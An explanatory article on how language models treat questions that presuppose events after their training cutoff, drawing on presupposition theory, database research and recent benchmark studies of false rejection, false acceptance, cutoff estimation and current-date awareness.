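# How AI Models Should Answer Questions That Assume Events After Their Training Cutoff

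## Questions that take a recent event for granted

A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, learns from text collected up to some date. People keep using the model for months or years after that date, and some of their questions assume things that have happened in the meantime. Suppose a tenant writes: "My landlord told me yesterday that my rent goes up in six weeks. Now that the Rent Notice Act requires 90 days' notice, do I have to pay the increase?" In this example, the model's training text ends in April 2026, and a legislature passed the fictional act that September. The text contains nothing about the act but a good deal about the older rule, which let landlords raise the rent on 30 days' notice. From its training alone, the model cannot tell whether the tenant is reporting news or has misread a headline about a bill that never passed.

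### Premises and training cutoffs

The act's existence is a *premise* of the tenant's question, something the question takes for granted and that must be true for it to have a straightforward answer. Linguists call this a presupposition, and they disagree about how much it depends on the words and how much on what the speaker expects others to know. *Which Linguist Invented the Lightbulb?* (Kim, Pavlick and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the idea with the remark "I love my hedgehog". The speaker never states that they own a hedgehog, but the remark is out of place if they don't. The paper's title is a *false-premise question*, a question with at least one false premise, because no linguist invented the lightbulb. In January 2021, Google's search engine answered it with "Thomas Edison". A *true-premise question* is one whose premises are all true.

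Most questions have several premises. The tenant also assumes there is a landlord and a tenancy, and a model can accept those on the tenant's word because nobody expects its training data to cover them. But the act is a public event, and the training data would probably have covered it if it had passed a year earlier.

A model's *training cutoff* is the date after which its training data contains little or nothing. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a boundary beyond which a model cannot give accurate information without consulting outside sources. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists a cutoff of April 30, 2026. Such dates are approximate. The model card for Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* gives March 2026 but warns that the model's knowledge may stop at January 2025 in some fields. A *post-cutoff premise* is a premise about a real or imaginary event dated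 after the cutoff, such as the passage of a law in September, whether or not that law exists.

A model can stay in use long after its training data ends. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) page, the company released the model on September 1, 2026, with a training data cutoff in June, and will not retire it before September 2027. By then, users will be able to ask about more than a year of laws, deaths and elections that it was not trained on.

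Some deployed models can search the web for such events. For example, OpenAI lists web search among the tools that GPT-6 Astra supports. Other models can use only what they learned in training, either because they do not support a search tool or because an administrator has disabled it. Anthropic's *Models overview* mentions that administrators can do this.

### Known true, known false and unknown

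For a model without search, a premise can be *known true*, *known false* or *unknown*. It is known true if the training data supports it, as it would support a tenancy law from 2015. It is known false if the data rules it out. *CREPE* (Yu, Min and colleagues, 2022), a collection of questions from the online forum Reddit, includes one from a person who wonders how anything ever moves if every action has an equal and opposite reaction. The person wrongly assumes that both forces act on the same object, and no later event could make that true. A premise is unknown if the data neither supports it nor rules it out, possibly because the event is too recent.

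Systems that check premises have sometimes failed to distinguish unknown premises from false ones. Kim, Pavlick and colleagues labelled each premise "verifiable" or "not verifiable" against a single Wikipedia page, so a false premise and a true one that the page omitted received the same label. *LLMpedia* (2026), a project that writes out a model's knowledge as encyclopedia articles and checks them, instead labels claims "supported", "refuted" or "insufficient". Its instructions to the checking model state that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence. According to the paper, a naive checker without this rule treats missing evidence as contradiction and finds far too many false claims.

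Even this rule needs an addition before it fits the tenant's question. The *LLMpedia* instructions allow "refuted" when the evidence contains a statement incompatible with the claim, such as a founding date of 1920 when the claim gives 1850. That works for a founding date because it is fixed, but a legislature can change a notice period. According to the model's training data, landlords must give 30 days' notice, which appears incompatible with 90 days, but that was the law in April and doesn't show what a legislature did in September. When a fact can change, old evidence refutes a new claim only if it also rules out the change. The old notice period doesn't rule out a new one, so it isn't enough to reject the tenant's premise. A model can, however, reject from memory the premise that a politician who died in 2020 signed an act in 2026.

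### Why an unknown premise looks false

Unknown and false premises are hard for a model to tell apart in practice, though easy to separate in principle, because it finds no support for either in its memory. A model could have learned from every tenancy statute in the country and still have no record of a Rent Notice Act, either because the act does not exist or because it is only two months old.

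*HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) measured this confusion by asking models to tell genuine bibliographic entries from fabricated ones without looking anything up. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 wrongly called 41.1% of the genuine entries fabricated for papers from 2021 to 2023. For papers from 2024 and 2025, the share rose to 75.9%, and eight of the models tested fell between 59.5% and 88.7% because they treated unfamiliar papers as fake. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7, the Anthropic models with the latest cutoffs in the test, stayed at 12.0% and 7.3%, though the experiment could not establish whether they were more careful or had seen those papers in training. Changing the wording of the prompt can alone move such a rate by 10 to 37 percentage points, so the exact figures deserve less weight than the pattern.

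Results on news are similar. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *One Fabrication Is Enough*, asked models whether passages about events after their cutoffs were fabricated. The models answered yes for the invented story, but also for nearly half of the genuine news. Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026), in *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, found the same tendency in systems built to catch false premises. The fact-checking component rejects too many premises that it merely cannot prove. Most of their questions were not about recent events, which suggests that the tendency to treat unsupported claims as false is general. A training cutoff greatly increases the number of claims a model cannot support.

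The other source of confusion is the *stale fact*, something that was true at the training cutoff but has since changed. The 30-day rule is one example. Research papers contain stale facts too. In 2021, Kim, Pavlick and colleagues used the current monarch of the United Kingdom as an example of a question with a plain answer, and gave the answer as Elizabeth II. If a model with a cutoff in that year were later asked about the coronation of Charles III, its training data would include no such coronation and would name Elizabeth II as the monarch. A stale fact therefore makes the question's premise appear contradicted as well as unsupported.

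A model can favor an outdated fact even when it has learned the newer one. Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*, tested four small open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) on 8,746 changes of office, such as one head of government succeeding another. When asked plainly who holds the post, each model rated the former holder as more likely than the successor in just over half of the cases. Often the model had not learned the newer name well enough. But even where the researchers could show that the model was able to produce the newer name, it still favored the old one in 4% to 10% of cases. Adding a date to the question, as in "As of 2024", brought out the newer name in 61% to 81% of these conflicts. If the change happened after the training cutoff, adding a date can't bring out the newer name, because the model hasn't learned it.

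German tenancy law provides a real counterpart to the invented act. Until the end of 2024, tenants who objected to a termination on grounds of hardship had to send a signed letter, but since January 1, 2025 an email has been enough. *Asking For An Old Friend* (Prior, Schultz and Grabmair, 2026) tested two models on 115 legal cases based on this change and others like it. Each case came out differently under the new law, and the models had earlier cutoffs and no search. ChatGPT-5.1 reached the right outcome in 40% of the cases and Claude Sonnet 3.7 in 24%. Many cases had only two possible outcomes, so random guessing would have done better than 40%. The models mostly applied the repealed rule with confidence, and neither produced fully correct legal reasoning for a single case. The instructions supplied a set phrase for cases where the information was insufficient, which Claude Sonnet 3.7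 used 22 times and ChatGPT-5.1 never used.

Those cases do not mention the change in the law, so the models had no premise about it to accept or reject. The tenant in the Rent Notice Act example did tell the model what changed, but whether that helps depends on how the model uses the information.

### Four replies

A model can treat a premise that it cannot confirm in four ways. The table shows each as a reply to the tenant.

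| Reply | What it does with the premise | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | Treats it as true without comment | "No, six weeks' notice is too short, so you don't have to pay the increase yet." |
| Conditional answer | States what follows if it is true, without asserting it | "If the act is in force and requires 90 days' notice, you don't have to pay the increase yet." |
| Flag | States that the model cannot confirm it, with no verdict | "I can't confirm that the Rent Notice Act has passed, because it may be newer than my training data." |
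| Rejection | States that it is false | "There is no Rent Notice Act, and six weeks' notice is enough, so you do have to pay." |

The direct and conditional answers give the same advice and differ by little more than an "if", but only the direct answer has the model accept that the act exists. A flag and a rejection can both sound like doubt, but a rejection is a claim about the law, while a flag describes the model's knowledge and stays correct whether or not the act passed.

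A reply can also combine these approaches. If the model gives a flag followed by a conditional answer, the tenant learns what the model could not confirm and what to do if the act is real. Following the flag with "under the 30-day rule you would have to pay" is riskier, because a hurried reader may remember only the second half, which has nearly the same effect as a rejection. The model can give a conditional answer here because the tenant supplied the 90 days. If the tenant had asked what the act says about deposits, the model would have had no terms on which to base a conditional answer, and a direct answer would have been a guess.

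Kim, Pavlick and colleagues studied a forerunner of the flag. They compared several ways of telling a user that a question had no answer, including simply saying so and naming the premise the system could not verify, such as that anyone sells Japanese dwarf flying squirrels. Five raters, judging 100 questions, preferred the replies that named the premise. The study did not include a conditional answer, so it shows only that a flag is better than an unexplained refusal. For the Reddit questions, Yu and colleagues recommend a correction, which rejects the premise and gives the right information. That is good advice when the premise is known to be false, as with the two forces, but the model does not know whether the tenant's premise is true.

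A little prompting can move models from one type of reply to another. In the *HALLMARK* test, models reminded of their training cutoff called fewer recent papers fabricated, mostly because they withheld a verdict instead, a response close to a flag.

### Two errors and the people they harm

A model makes a *false rejection* when it rejects a true premise. If the act did pass, a model that denies it leads the tenant to pay an increase that the landlord had no right to charge yet. This error can affect anyone who tells a model about a real event after its cutoff. In January 2026, for example, chatbots denied that Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, had been captured. False rejections can also hurt people who never used the model. When a model calls a real paper fabricated, it casts suspicion on whoever cited it.

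A *false acceptance* is an answer that proceeds as if a false premise were true. If the bill failed and the model gives the direct answer anyway, the tenant withholds rent that is due and may face eviction, while the landlord goes unpaid. The tenant also becomes more confident in the mistaken belief. Wang and colleagues warn that models can reinforce users' false assumptions, and point to health care, law and politics as subjects on which people now ask models for advice.

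A model has more chances to reject a true premise than to accept a false one. Yu and colleagues found false premises in about 25% of their Reddit questions. Wang and colleagues labelled 100 questions from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and found false premises in about 13%. Most people who take something for granted are right, so a model that habitually rejects premises will mislead many more people than it protects. But neither study counted post-cutoff premises separately or measured how bad each error is. One tenant's eviction after relying on a nonexistent law may matter more than several tenants having to look up a real law that the model rejected.

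A conditional answer and a flag avoid both errors, because neither asserts that the act exists or that it does not. The tenant still has to check, which takes a few minutes for someone who knows where statutes are published and may not happen otherwise.

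## What listeners and databases do with a premise they cannot confirm

People often learn about something from a remark that takes it for granted. When a colleague says "I can't come to the meeting because I have to pick up my cat at the vet", those who didn't know about the cat now do, and nobody asks for proof. Philosophers and linguists have long studied how listeners respond to such remarks. Computer scientists ran into the same problem in the 1970s, when they built databases that people could question in ordinary English.

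### When a premise fails

The classic example is "The king of France is bald", said when France has no king. In 1905 the philosopher Bertrand Russell argued that the sentence is false because part of its meaning is that such a king exists. In 1950 P. F. Strawson objected that the king must exist for the sentence to be true or false at all, so without a king it is neither. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Presupposition* (2011) gives a definition along Strawson's lines, in which one sentence presupposes another if the second must be true for the first to be true or false.

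In *Indirect Responses to Loaded Questions* (1978), the computer scientist S. Jerrold Kaplan applied this to questions. A question presupposes a claim if every direct answer, read together with the question, entails that claim. For example, answering "What day does John go to his weekly piano lesson?" with any day of the week implies that John takes weekly lessons. If he doesn't, no direct answer is correct. Likewise, answering the tenant's question about the Rent Notice Act with either "yes, you have to pay" or "no, you don't" implies that the act exists.

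Kaplan also described a weaker case, the *presumption*, which is a premise that all but one of a question's direct answers entail. "Did Sandy pass the prelims?" presumes that Sandy took them. "Yes" entails that she did, but "no" is correct even if she didn't. Suppose the tenant asks how many landlords the state has fined under the Rent Notice Act. If there is no such act, "none" is correct but leaves the tenant believing that the act exists. Kaplan argues that a cooperative speaker has to correct the mistake here too, because letting it pass implicitly confirms it.

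### The words that carry premises

Many premises come from particular words, which linguists call *triggers*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists ten kinds as a small sample. They include names, descriptions that begin with "the", verbs such as "know" and "stop", and clauses that begin with "after" or "since". *Notes on Presupposition* (Gawron, 2021) adds questions. "Why did the bill fail?" and "When did the bill fail?" both assume that the bill failed.

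A single question can combine several triggers. Consider "Why did Governor Ortiz stop opposing the Rent Notice Act after the senate passed it in September?" Its wording carries all of these premises:

| Words | Premise |
|---|---|
| "Governor Ortiz" | Someone named Ortiz is governor |
| "the Rent Notice Act" | There is one act or bill of that name |
| "stop opposing" | Ortiz used to oppose it |
| "Why did" | Ortiz did stop opposing it, and had a reason |
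| "the senate" | The state has a senate |
| "after the senate passed it" | The senate passed it, and Ortiz's change of mind came later |
| "in September" | The vote took place in September |

Training data that ends in April 2026 might show who the governor is and that the governor spoke against the bill in March, but it can't show the vote or the change of mind. If a model replies only "I can't confirm this," the reader has to guess which of these points it can't confirm.

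A standard test distinguishes a sentence's premises from its main message. Premises usually survive when the speaker negates the sentence, turns it into a question or puts "maybe" in front. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the sentence "It's the knave that stole the tarts". Someone who says "It isn't the knave that stole the tarts" or asks "Is it the knave that stole the tarts?" no longer claims that the knave did it, but still takes for granted that somebody stole the tarts. The test is less reliable for reports of what others think. If the tenant had written "My neighbor thinks the Rent Notice Act protects us", the tenant might well doubt that the act exists.

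Some premises have no trigger word. When Yu and colleagues sorted 50 of their false-premise questions from Reddit by type, only 6% were about whether something existed, while 22% assumed a false relationship, often a causal one, between facts. People who ask "Why did rents fall after the act passed?" may assume the act helped cause the fall, though no single word in the question implies this.

### How listeners accept news as background

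Strawson's idea concerns sentences and what makes them true or false. In the 1970s the philosopher Robert Stalnaker shifted attention to the people using them. For Stalnaker, a premise is something the speaker expects to find in the *common ground*, which is what everyone in the conversation takes for granted and assumes the others do too. Stephen Yablo argues in *Non-Catastrophic Presupposition Failure* that the two views are closer than they look, because Strawson had particular uses of a sentence in mind, and that is close to considering the speakers who use it.

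The remark about the cat looks like a counterexample to Stalnaker, because the speaker knows that the others have never heard of the cat, yet the remark is fine. Linguists call this an *informative presupposition*, in which the speaker conveys new information while seeming to assume it. Some critics thought such cases refuted the idea of common ground.

David Lewis argued in *Scorekeeping in a Language Game* (1979) that when someone says something that needs a premise nobody has yet shared, the premise comes into existence at that moment, within limits and provided that nobody objects. He called this *accommodation*. The score of a conversation tends to change so that whatever people say counts as correct play. In baseball, by contrast, a batter who walks to first base after three balls has broken the rules, and the count stays at three.

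In Lewis's version, the premise appears as if by magic. Von Fintel (2006), in *What is Presupposition Accommodation, Again?*, uses Stalnaker's cat example to explain it by timing. The common ground only has to include the cat by the time the listeners take in what the speaker said, not before the speaker says it. They hear the sentence, notice that it requires a cat, and work out that the speaker expects them to go along with that. If they have no objection, they add the cat to what they assume, and then the trip to the vet.

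Von Fintel gives two circumstances in which listeners accept a premise without asking for evidence. In one, they have no view of their own, believe that the speaker knows, and trust the speaker not to mislead them. In the other, they don't care whether the premise is true and would rather keep the conversation going. People who write announcements can exploit the same habit. When a college writes "We regret that children cannot accompany their parents to commencement exercises", parents learn the rule from a sentence that asserts only the college's regret.

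The tenant's "Now that the Rent Notice Act requires 90 days' notice" has the same form as the college's announcement, but neither of von Fintel's circumstances clearly applies. A tenant has no special authority on what a legislature did, and people are wrong about that fairly often, whereas they are rarely wrong about whether they own a cat. The model also can't treat the premise as unimportant, because the answer depends on it.

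Accommodation changes what people assume, which is sometimes all a conversation needs, but it doesn't change the facts. The philosopher Richmond Thomason, whom von Fintel quotes, points out that acting as if a flat tire were fine won't repair it. Similarly, a landlord and a tenant who both assume that the act exists can discuss it smoothly, but a court will still look for the act.

Von Fintel writes that listeners are unlikely to accommodate a premise that everyone takes to be false. Benbaji-Elhadad and Doron, in *How is presupposition accommodation constrained, again?*, note that controversial or surprising information also resists accommodation, though they argue that the standard theory doesn't seem to explain why. Both limits make sense among people who know roughly the same things, but they work less well for a model with a training cutoff. An outdated fact, such as the 30-day rule,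 can make a true premise look like one that everybody knows is false. Real news is also often surprising, especially to anyone who missed the months leading up to it.

A listener can also go along with a premise without believing it. Lewis allows for this at the start of the paper, where he says the parties take things for granted "or at least they purport to", perhaps only for the sake of the argument. A conditional answer makes this acceptance explicit.

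Objecting to a premise takes more effort, because an ordinary "no" disputes only the main claim. In a Stanford course handout, Potts gives the example "Sam quit smoking". Someone who replies "No, he didn't" or "I doubt it" disputes that Sam quit, but still assumes that he smoked. To challenge that assumption, a listener has to interrupt, typically with something like "Hey, wait a minute". Potts traces the study of such phrases to a 1976 paper by Benny Shanon and a 2004 paper by von Fintel. Linguists now use them to test for premises. If "Hey, wait a minute, I didn't know that" is a natural reply to a piece of information, that information was probably a premise.

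Potts's two examples of the interruption are "I didn't know that Sam smoked!" and "Sam never smoked!" The first describes what the listener knows, as a flag does, while the second rejects the premise. English speakers use nearly the same opening for both, so a model that has learned to say "wait a minute" still has to decide which of the two it is justified in saying next.

### Why asking is some evidence

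Kaplan points out that people in a cooperative conversation don't ask questions whose premises they believe to be false, because that would leave the other person no correct answer to give. So a listener can infer from the tenant's question that the tenant finds its premise at least believable. That belief is evidence about what the legislature did only to the extent that people's beliefs about new laws depend on whether the laws passed.

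How much a question should change a listener's confidence in its premise depends on how likely someone is to ask it if the premise is true, divided by how likely they are to ask it if the premise is false. By Bayes' rule, the odds that the premise is true after the question equal the odds before it multiplied by this ratio. Suppose that before reading the tenant's message, a model would give a 10% chance, or odds of 1 to 9, that the state has passed such an act since April. If people are 20 times as likely to ask about the act when it exists, the odds become 20 to 9, or about 69%. These numbers are made up, but they show how an event that seemed unlikely can become probable once somebody mentions it in passing.

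The ratio can be much lower if a false report that the bill passed has been going around, because many people will then ask in good faith about a law that doesn't exist. With a ratio of 2, the chance that the bill passed rises only from 10% to 18% in this example. The people who asked the false-premise questions on Reddit presumably believed their premises too.

Sometimes the asker doesn't believe the premise. A person who writes test questions for language models may invent a law to see whether the model goes along with it. If they would have asked the same question whether or not the law existed, the ratio is 1 and the question is no evidence that the law exists. Kaplan's inference assumes a cooperative conversation, and a test of this kind isn't one. Loaded questions in an argument aren't cooperative either. For example, answering "yes" or "no" to "Have you stopped cheating on your exams?"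 admits to the cheating. *Questions, Presuppositions and Fallacies* (Moldovan 2022) analyzes such questions and connects them with informative and persuasive presuppositions. An activist who asks a chatbot why the governor betrayed the state's tenants may care more about getting the betrayal accepted than about learning the reason.

Psychologists call it *epistemic vigilance* when a listener keeps track of whether a source is competent and honest. A true statement can also mislead. *A Computational Account of Epistemic Vigilance*, by Fang, Hawkins and colleagues, gives the example of an investigator with drug-company funding who truthfully reports that some patients improved but leaves out that most did not. A premise about a new law can mislead in the same way. The Rent Notice Act may well have passed in September with a 90-day notice requirement, but that requirement may not take effect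 until January.

Language models have some of this vigilance. Wu, Liu and Oktar (2025) found in *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?* that models take a speaker's motives into account in basic tests, but do so less well in new real-world settings. The tenant has an obvious interest in a longer notice period, but also has strong reason to get the law right before withholding rent.

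Myra Cheng, Robert Hawkins and Dan Jurafsky (2026) argue that language models often fail to challenge harmful beliefs because they accommodate users' assumptions by default and are not vigilant enough. The same factors that influence human listeners influenced the models: whether the belief was the main point of the message or background, how it was worded, and how reliable its source seemed. Adding the phrase "wait a minute" made models better at challenging false beliefs, including those in *Cancer-Myth* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a set of patients' questions with false premises. The models still seldom challenged beliefs that were fine. This is good evidence that models accommodate too much when they have the knowledge to recognize a false belief. It is weaker evidence about post-cutoff premises, because a model can recognize a medical myth from its training data but not a new law.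 A prompt that makes a model more suspicious could help it catch the myth but also lead it to deny that the law exists.

### A database that corrected its users

Kaplan wrote about loaded questions because databases were answering them badly. If you asked a university's database which students failed CIS500 in spring 1977, it might return an empty list. If you then asked whether anyone failed, it would answer no, and if you asked how many passed, it would answer zero. You would learn that the university didn't offer CIS500 that spring only if you thought to ask. The first three answers are correct but useless, which Kaplan called *stonewalling*.

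Kaplan's program CO-OP was designed to avoid it. The program turned a question into a small diagram of sets and the relations between them. "Which students got Fs in Linguistics courses?" became a chain of four sets: students, Fs, courses and Linguistics. CO-OP first ran the whole query. If it got a result, it gave the answer and stopped. If the result was empty, it ran each connected piece of the diagram as a separate query, checking whether there were any students, any Linguistics courses, any students who got Fs, and so on. This question has nine such pieces, each corresponding to an assumption the user made. When more than one piece came back empty, CO-OP reported the smallest, since that was the most basic mistake. If the database had no Linguistics courses, the user would read "I don't know of any linguistics courses" instead of "None".

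The method needed very little world knowledge. CO-OP found the premises in the structure of the question and tested them with the same machinery it used to answer questions. Kaplan tried it on a working database of research projects and their sponsors at the National Center for Atmospheric Research. In a sample session, a hypothetical department head looking for funding asks who sponsors active projects in mass storage. CO-OP replies that it doesn't know of any projects in mass storage, so the department head can stop looking for their sponsors.

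CO-OP looks for a false premise when a database query comes back empty, as a query about a nonexistent course does. Language models lack this signal. A model asked about a nonexistent act can produce a fluent paragraph about it, so something else has to prompt the check.

CO-OP's wording also hides the assumption that the database lists every course the university has. Kaplan calls "I don't know of any linguistics courses" a correction and says that it entails the direct answer "None", which follows only if that assumption is true. The reply itself sounds like a flag, a remark about the limits of what the program knows.

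### Closed and open worlds

In the same year, 1978, the computer scientist Raymond Reiter gave that assumption a name and a precise form. Under the *closed-world assumption*, anything that a database doesn't record, and that doesn't follow from what it records, is false. If *D* is the database, a program that makes the assumption reasons from a larger set of statements:

*D* together with "not *P*", for every simple fact *P* that *D* does not entail.

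The closed-world assumption saves work because a university can list the courses it offers without also listing the thousands it doesn't. Under the *open-world assumption*, a missing fact is unknown rather than false.

Which of the two is right depends on how someone keeps the record. Suppose a university lets no course run until the registrar has entered it. Then the following holds for every course:

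If the university offered it, the register lists it.

If the register lists every course the university offered, then a course missing from it was not offered. This closed-world inference is sound, so when the register has no entry for CIS500 in spring 1977, "CIS500 was not offered in spring 1977" is a justified rejection, and calling the matter unknown would be needlessly cautious.

Now suppose that someone copied the register in December 1976, before the registrar entered the spring courses, and that CO-OP runs on the copy. The copy may be flawless, with every course offered up to that day. But the rule that it satisfies is narrower:

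If the university offered a course by December 1976, the copy lists it.

So a course missing from the copy was not offered by December 1976, but it may have been offered in the spring. If CO-OP still treats a missing course as nonexistent, it will answer that CIS500 doesn't exist even while students are taking it. The program can't detect this mistake by finding an error in the copy, because the copy has none. The mistake is applying the closed-world assumption past the date on which the record stops.

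A model that rejects the tenant's premise because it has no record of a Rent Notice Act makes the same mistake. Even if its training data covered every statute in the country up to April 2026, it could conclude only that no such act had passed by then. Real training data is less complete, and a model may fail to recall something that was in it, so the closed-world inference is also risky for obscure laws from before the cutoff. It is safer for subjects the data covers thoroughly, so a model with no record of a world war in 1985 can reasonably say that there wasn't one.

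Facts that a record does contain, like the 30-day rule, need a similar date. The December copy might list the lecturer for a course that runs every term, but it doesn't show who teaches it in the spring.

Kaplan's reply would be safe on the December copy if it included the date the records end: "I don't know of any CIS500 class in spring 1977, but my records end in December 1976." A student could then see that the class may be missing only because the records stop too early. The program can add this date only if it has the date stored and can determine that spring 1977 comes later.

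## How a model judges whether a premise is newer than its knowledge

To judge whether the Rent Notice Act is newer than its training data, a language model needs the approximate date the data ends, today's date, and some indication of whether notice periods can change between the two. Unless someone supplies this information, the model has to infer it from its training data, and its inferences are often wrong.

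### Where the training data ends

A model's knowledge usually fades out over the months before its cutoff. People keep writing about an event for years after it happens, so training data that ends in April 2026 contains only the first reports of news from that March and far more about 2023. Developers also train models in stages. During *pretraining*, a model learns to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text. Later stages use smaller collections, such as example conversations, which may end at a different date.

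A model may know that an event happened but know little else about it. On July 1, 2025, Vietnam merged its 63 provinces into 34 and replaced its 10,035 wards, the smallest administrative units, with 3,321 new ones. In *ViAdminShift*, Phan and Nguyen (2026) found that GPT-6, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 could name the new province for every province that had been merged into another. But they gave the right new name for only 40% to 65% of renamed wards, even when the question mentioned the reform. They often could not confirm a premise about a particular ward, even though they could confirm one about the reform itself.

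Pęzik and colleagues built LLMLagBench to measure where a model's knowledge ends. They collected about 80,000 news items from 2021 to 2025, used a language model to draft some 8,400 questions from them, and selected by hand 1,713 that were hard to answer before the news broke. They asked 35 models these questions, about seven for each week of news, and told the models to write "I don't know" rather than speculate. Another model graded each answer from 0 to 2 for agreement with the correct one, and its grades closely matched those of two human annotators. The researchers then used an algorithm to look for dates at which a model's average grade dropped abruptly.

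The table compares those drops with the cutoff that each developer declared and the cutoff that the model gave when asked.

| Model | Developer's cutoff | Model's own answer | Measured drops |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 |
| Grok-4 | November 2024 | Late 2023 | November 2024, January 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023, December 2024 |
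| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2023 | December 2023 | February 2023, September 2023 |
| gpt-oss-120b | Mid-2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 |

The decline can be gradual. Claude Sonnet 4's average grade was 1.25 for news up to February 2023, 0.93 from then until December 2024, and 0.05 afterward. At least 13 of the 35 models, from nine developers, had a drop in February 2023. A change in the web data that the developers share, or harder questions from that month on, would explain this coincidence better than the suggestion by Pęzik and colleagues that such partial cutoffs reflect different phases of training. Their explanation may be right for some models, but nine companies are unlikely to have all finished a training phase with data from the same month.

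Models tend to place their own cutoffs too early. Of the 23 models with a cutoff declared by their developers, 17 gave an earlier date when asked and the other six gave the same date. This is probably because a model's pretraining data contains little about the model itself, which didn't exist yet, but a good deal about its predecessors. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b gave its cutoff as September 2021, the date OpenAI declared for the much older GPT-3.5. Models could also guess too early because their training data includes relatively little about the last few months before the cutoff.

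A model's knowledge also ends at different times for different subjects. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 2,226 dated facts about the US economy, such as a month's inflation rate or a company's month-end share price. Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy fell to chance on facts from after mid-2021, more than two years before its last drop on the news questions. The model had apparently seen enough news about 2022 to learn who won an election that year, but not enough to learn the exchange rate in March.

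Qian and colleagues also had the models state, with each answer, whether they knew it or were guessing. GPT-5 stopped claiming knowledge in the third quarter of 2024, the same quarter in which its accuracy fell and OpenAI had placed its cutoff. Llama 3.3 70B went on claiming knowledge for seven quarters after its accuracy had fallen to chance. But GPT-5's "I do not know" was a poor sign that a fact was recent. Among the facts used to measure knowledge, GPT-5 said it didn't know nearly half of those from before its cutoff, yet it then picked the right value for 75% of the ones it said it didn't know. A model that can't recall the Rent Notice Act therefore can't conclude that the act must be new.

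Misplacing the cutoff causes different errors depending on the direction. If a model places it too late, the model assumes its data covers months that are missing, and it may reject a real law from those months because it finds no record of the law. If it places the cutoff too early, it may treat an invented law from 2024 as possibly too new, even though its data covers 2024 well enough to reject the law.

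### What today's date is

When nobody states the date, a model can only estimate it, and the cutoff is a bad estimate. Most people who use Claude Fable 5.1, for example, will use it three to fifteen months after its cutoff, or later. Assuming that most of a year has passed would usually be more accurate than assuming that no time has passed.

Models don't seem to make this adjustment. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) measured the year a model treats as current in two ways. After fine-tuning (further training on example conversations), both results were within a year of the end of the training data.

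One measure, the *associative year*, comes from verb tense. If a model continues "In 1960 there" with "was", it is treating 1960 as past. The researchers ran through the years and compared the probability of "was" and "were" with that of "is", "are" and "will". The associative year is the first year for which

*P*(past tense) < *P*(present or future tense).

In 13 models that had only been pretrained, one method for estimating a model's cutoff was off by an average of about ten months. An older method, based on how well a model predicts dated versions of Wikipedia articles, was off by 2.7 years.

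The other measure, the *declarative year*, is the year a model gives when asked. The researchers used ten prompts, such as one requesting a story about the current year, and averaged the answers. After pretraining, the small model OLMo2-1B's answers averaged 2011 and varied widely across prompts. After fine-tuning, it answered 2023 every time. When the researchers added 200 to the years in the fine-tuning data, the model's answer also rose by 200.

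They then tried to change both years by adding the sentence "The current year is [year]" to the *system prompt*, the standing instructions that a developer places before a conversation. They tested every year from 1900 to 2250. A version of OLMo2-1B that had seen such a sentence during fine-tuning stated the new year correctly in 94.6% of the 351 cases, but it switched from past to present tense at that year in only six (1.7%). Whatever year the prompt gave, the switch fell between 2019 and 2030.

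Larger models did somewhat better. Qwen3.5-27B always stated the year given in the prompt, and its tenses matched that year 53% of the time, the highest rate of any model tested. Rewriting parts of OLMo2-1B's weights could change either the declarative year or the associative year, but no edit changed both. The researchers traced the associative year to a fairly consistent mechanism, centered on the year in the prompt and similar to the one that recalls facts, but found no consistent mechanism for the declarative year.

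These results suggest that a model can correctly report that it is December 2026 and still treat September 2026 as the future. If so, the model would judge the tenant's act less plausible than the stated date warrants. But the experiment measured tenses, and the researchers never asked a model whether an event had happened. Most of the 351 years were also far from any date on which someone would use the model. The prompt did work for 2029, six years after the training data ended, a more realistic gap than two centuries.

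In another test, they gave models with data up to 2023 the beginnings of sentences about named events, including "During the Winter Olympics in Milan and Cortina, there". Those games took place in 2026, but the models preferred the past tense. Naming an event without its year was apparently not enough to make them treat it as a future event. A model might therefore treat a question that mentions "the Rent Notice Act" differently from one that mentions "the act passed in September 2026", though they did not test this.

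Phan and Nguyen tested a more ordinary kind of question. They asked models which province a Vietnamese address belongs to, using addresses from before the provincial reform. At least 20 of the 67 models knew about the reform, but when the question had no date, 14 of those 20 gave only the new province for at most 11% of the addresses. Putting today's date in the system prompt often changed little. With step-by-step reasoning off, ten of twelve models still gave only the old province in 68% to 100% of cases. Adding "as of" and the date to the question worked much better. With reasoning on as well, seven of eight models never gave only the old province. The researchers also gave six models a tool that looks up the date, without telling them to use it, and five never did.

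Phan and Nguyen had not planned to compare date positions, and these figures come from only 80 addresses. But when they repeated the comparison with six models on 300 addresses, with reasoning switched off, putting the date in the question again reduced outdated answers for every model. All of these models had learned about the reform, so the test shows how readily they apply a date to a change covered in their training. Applying it to a change that was not covered, such as the tenant's act, is presumably harder.

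### Which facts can change

A model that has both dates still has to judge whether the event could have happened between them. The simplest way to estimate this is from how often such things happen. If a post changes hands on average *r* times a year, at random moments, the chance of at least one change in *t* years is

1 − *e*^(−*rt*).

If a football team changes coaches every two years on average, the chance of a change is 28% after eight months and 63% after two years. If monarchs reign for 25 years on average, the chances are about 3% and 8%. For a founding date, the chance stays at zero. Real changes are less random, since elections and legislative sessions follow calendars. But the estimate gives the model a starting probability, which it can raise based on the user's question.

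*MuLan* (Fierro, Garneau et al., 2024) compared how six language models handle changeable and fixed facts. It consistently found differences in the models' confidence, in their internal representations of the facts, and in how the facts responded to updates.

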